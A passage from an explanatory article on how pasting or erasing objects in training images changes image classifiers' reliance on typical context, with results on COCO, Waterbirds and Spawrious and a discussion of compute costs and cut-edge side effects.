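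X-Paste alone reduced the probe's gap on the synthetic scenes from 23.9 points to 8.1, and the last step reduced it to 6.0. Of that final 2.1-point drop, 1.3 points came from a lower score with typical companions (75.4 to 74.1) and 0.8 from a higher score with atypical ones (67.3 to 68.1).

On photographs, the gap narrowed mostly because the score fell for objects with typical companions. AAS reduced the COCO gap from 8.6 points to 5.9, as the atypical score rose by 1.0 point and the typical score fell by 1.7. The overall COCO score dropped from 74.6 to 73.0. Fine-tuning with the same kinds of pasted object had raised both the typical and atypical scores. The difference is probably because fine-tuning can improve how the encoder represents each object, whereas a probe that stops using a helpful association can only replace it with existing features.

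### Removing companions instead of adding them

Erasing a companion that misleads the classifier from the training photographs may be simpler than pasting in others. Gairola and colleagues tested erasure on the 35,858 COCO training photographs that contain exactly two categories. They picked one category as the target, painted over the other and removed its label, then fine-tuned DINOv3.

The gap on the synthetic scenes fell only from 20.0 points to 18.2, while the gap on COCO photographs widened from 4.8 to 5.2. They conclude that the classifier has to be trained on images of a target with varied other objects before it stops relying on the objects that usually appear with it. Training images of a cow alone, for example, don't teach it to recognize a cow beside a toilet.

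In the bird experiments, by contrast, blacking out the backgrounds of only the training images made a frozen DINOv2 classifier more accurate on Waterbird200. That edit removed the whole background from every training image, while the COCO edit left more than two thirds of the photographs unchanged. Erasing context may help when it is thorough, so the COCO result is weak evidence against the method in general.

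### Costs and side effects

Edited images make even a linear probe slower to train. A program can normally compute the features of each photograph once and reuse them, but every new composite has to pass through the encoder again. In the DINOv3 experiments, training a probe took about an hour and a half with ordinary images and seven to eleven hours with composites, though the runs did not all use the same type of processor. Generating the additional scenes for AAS took roughly 180 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning also produces a separate encoder for each task.

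All these methods depend on knowing where the objects are. AutoBackSwap can learn this from a few hundred rough masks, but AAS needs outlines of the objects it pastes and a record of which objects appear together. COCO provides both, but the owner of a collection with only one species name per photograph would first have to run a segmenter and an object detector. Roder and Schweighofer note that general segmenters may do badly on scientific or industrial images, which are unlike the segmenters' training images.

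Pasting also leaves a cut edge around the target, and if every training image has one, a classifier may learn to rely on it, even though real photographs lack it. Testing on Waterbirds cannot reveal this problem, because its test images are composites too. Spawrious is a more informative test because its images have no pasted objects. AutoBackSwap raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on the hard one-to-one version of Spawrious from 71.7% to 81.4%, so its benefit does not depend on cut edges in the test images. But Spawrious is also synthetic, as is Roder and Schweighofer's third benchmark, a set of generated vehicle pictures. The method still needs to be tested on unedited photographs of animals in unfamiliar places.

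Finally, pasting at random teaches the classifier to ignore context that may be useful. A pond, for example, can help it identify a duck half hidden by reeds. For someone who will only photograph birds at the same few ponds, a classifier trained with AutoBackSwap could make more mistakes than one trained on the original images.
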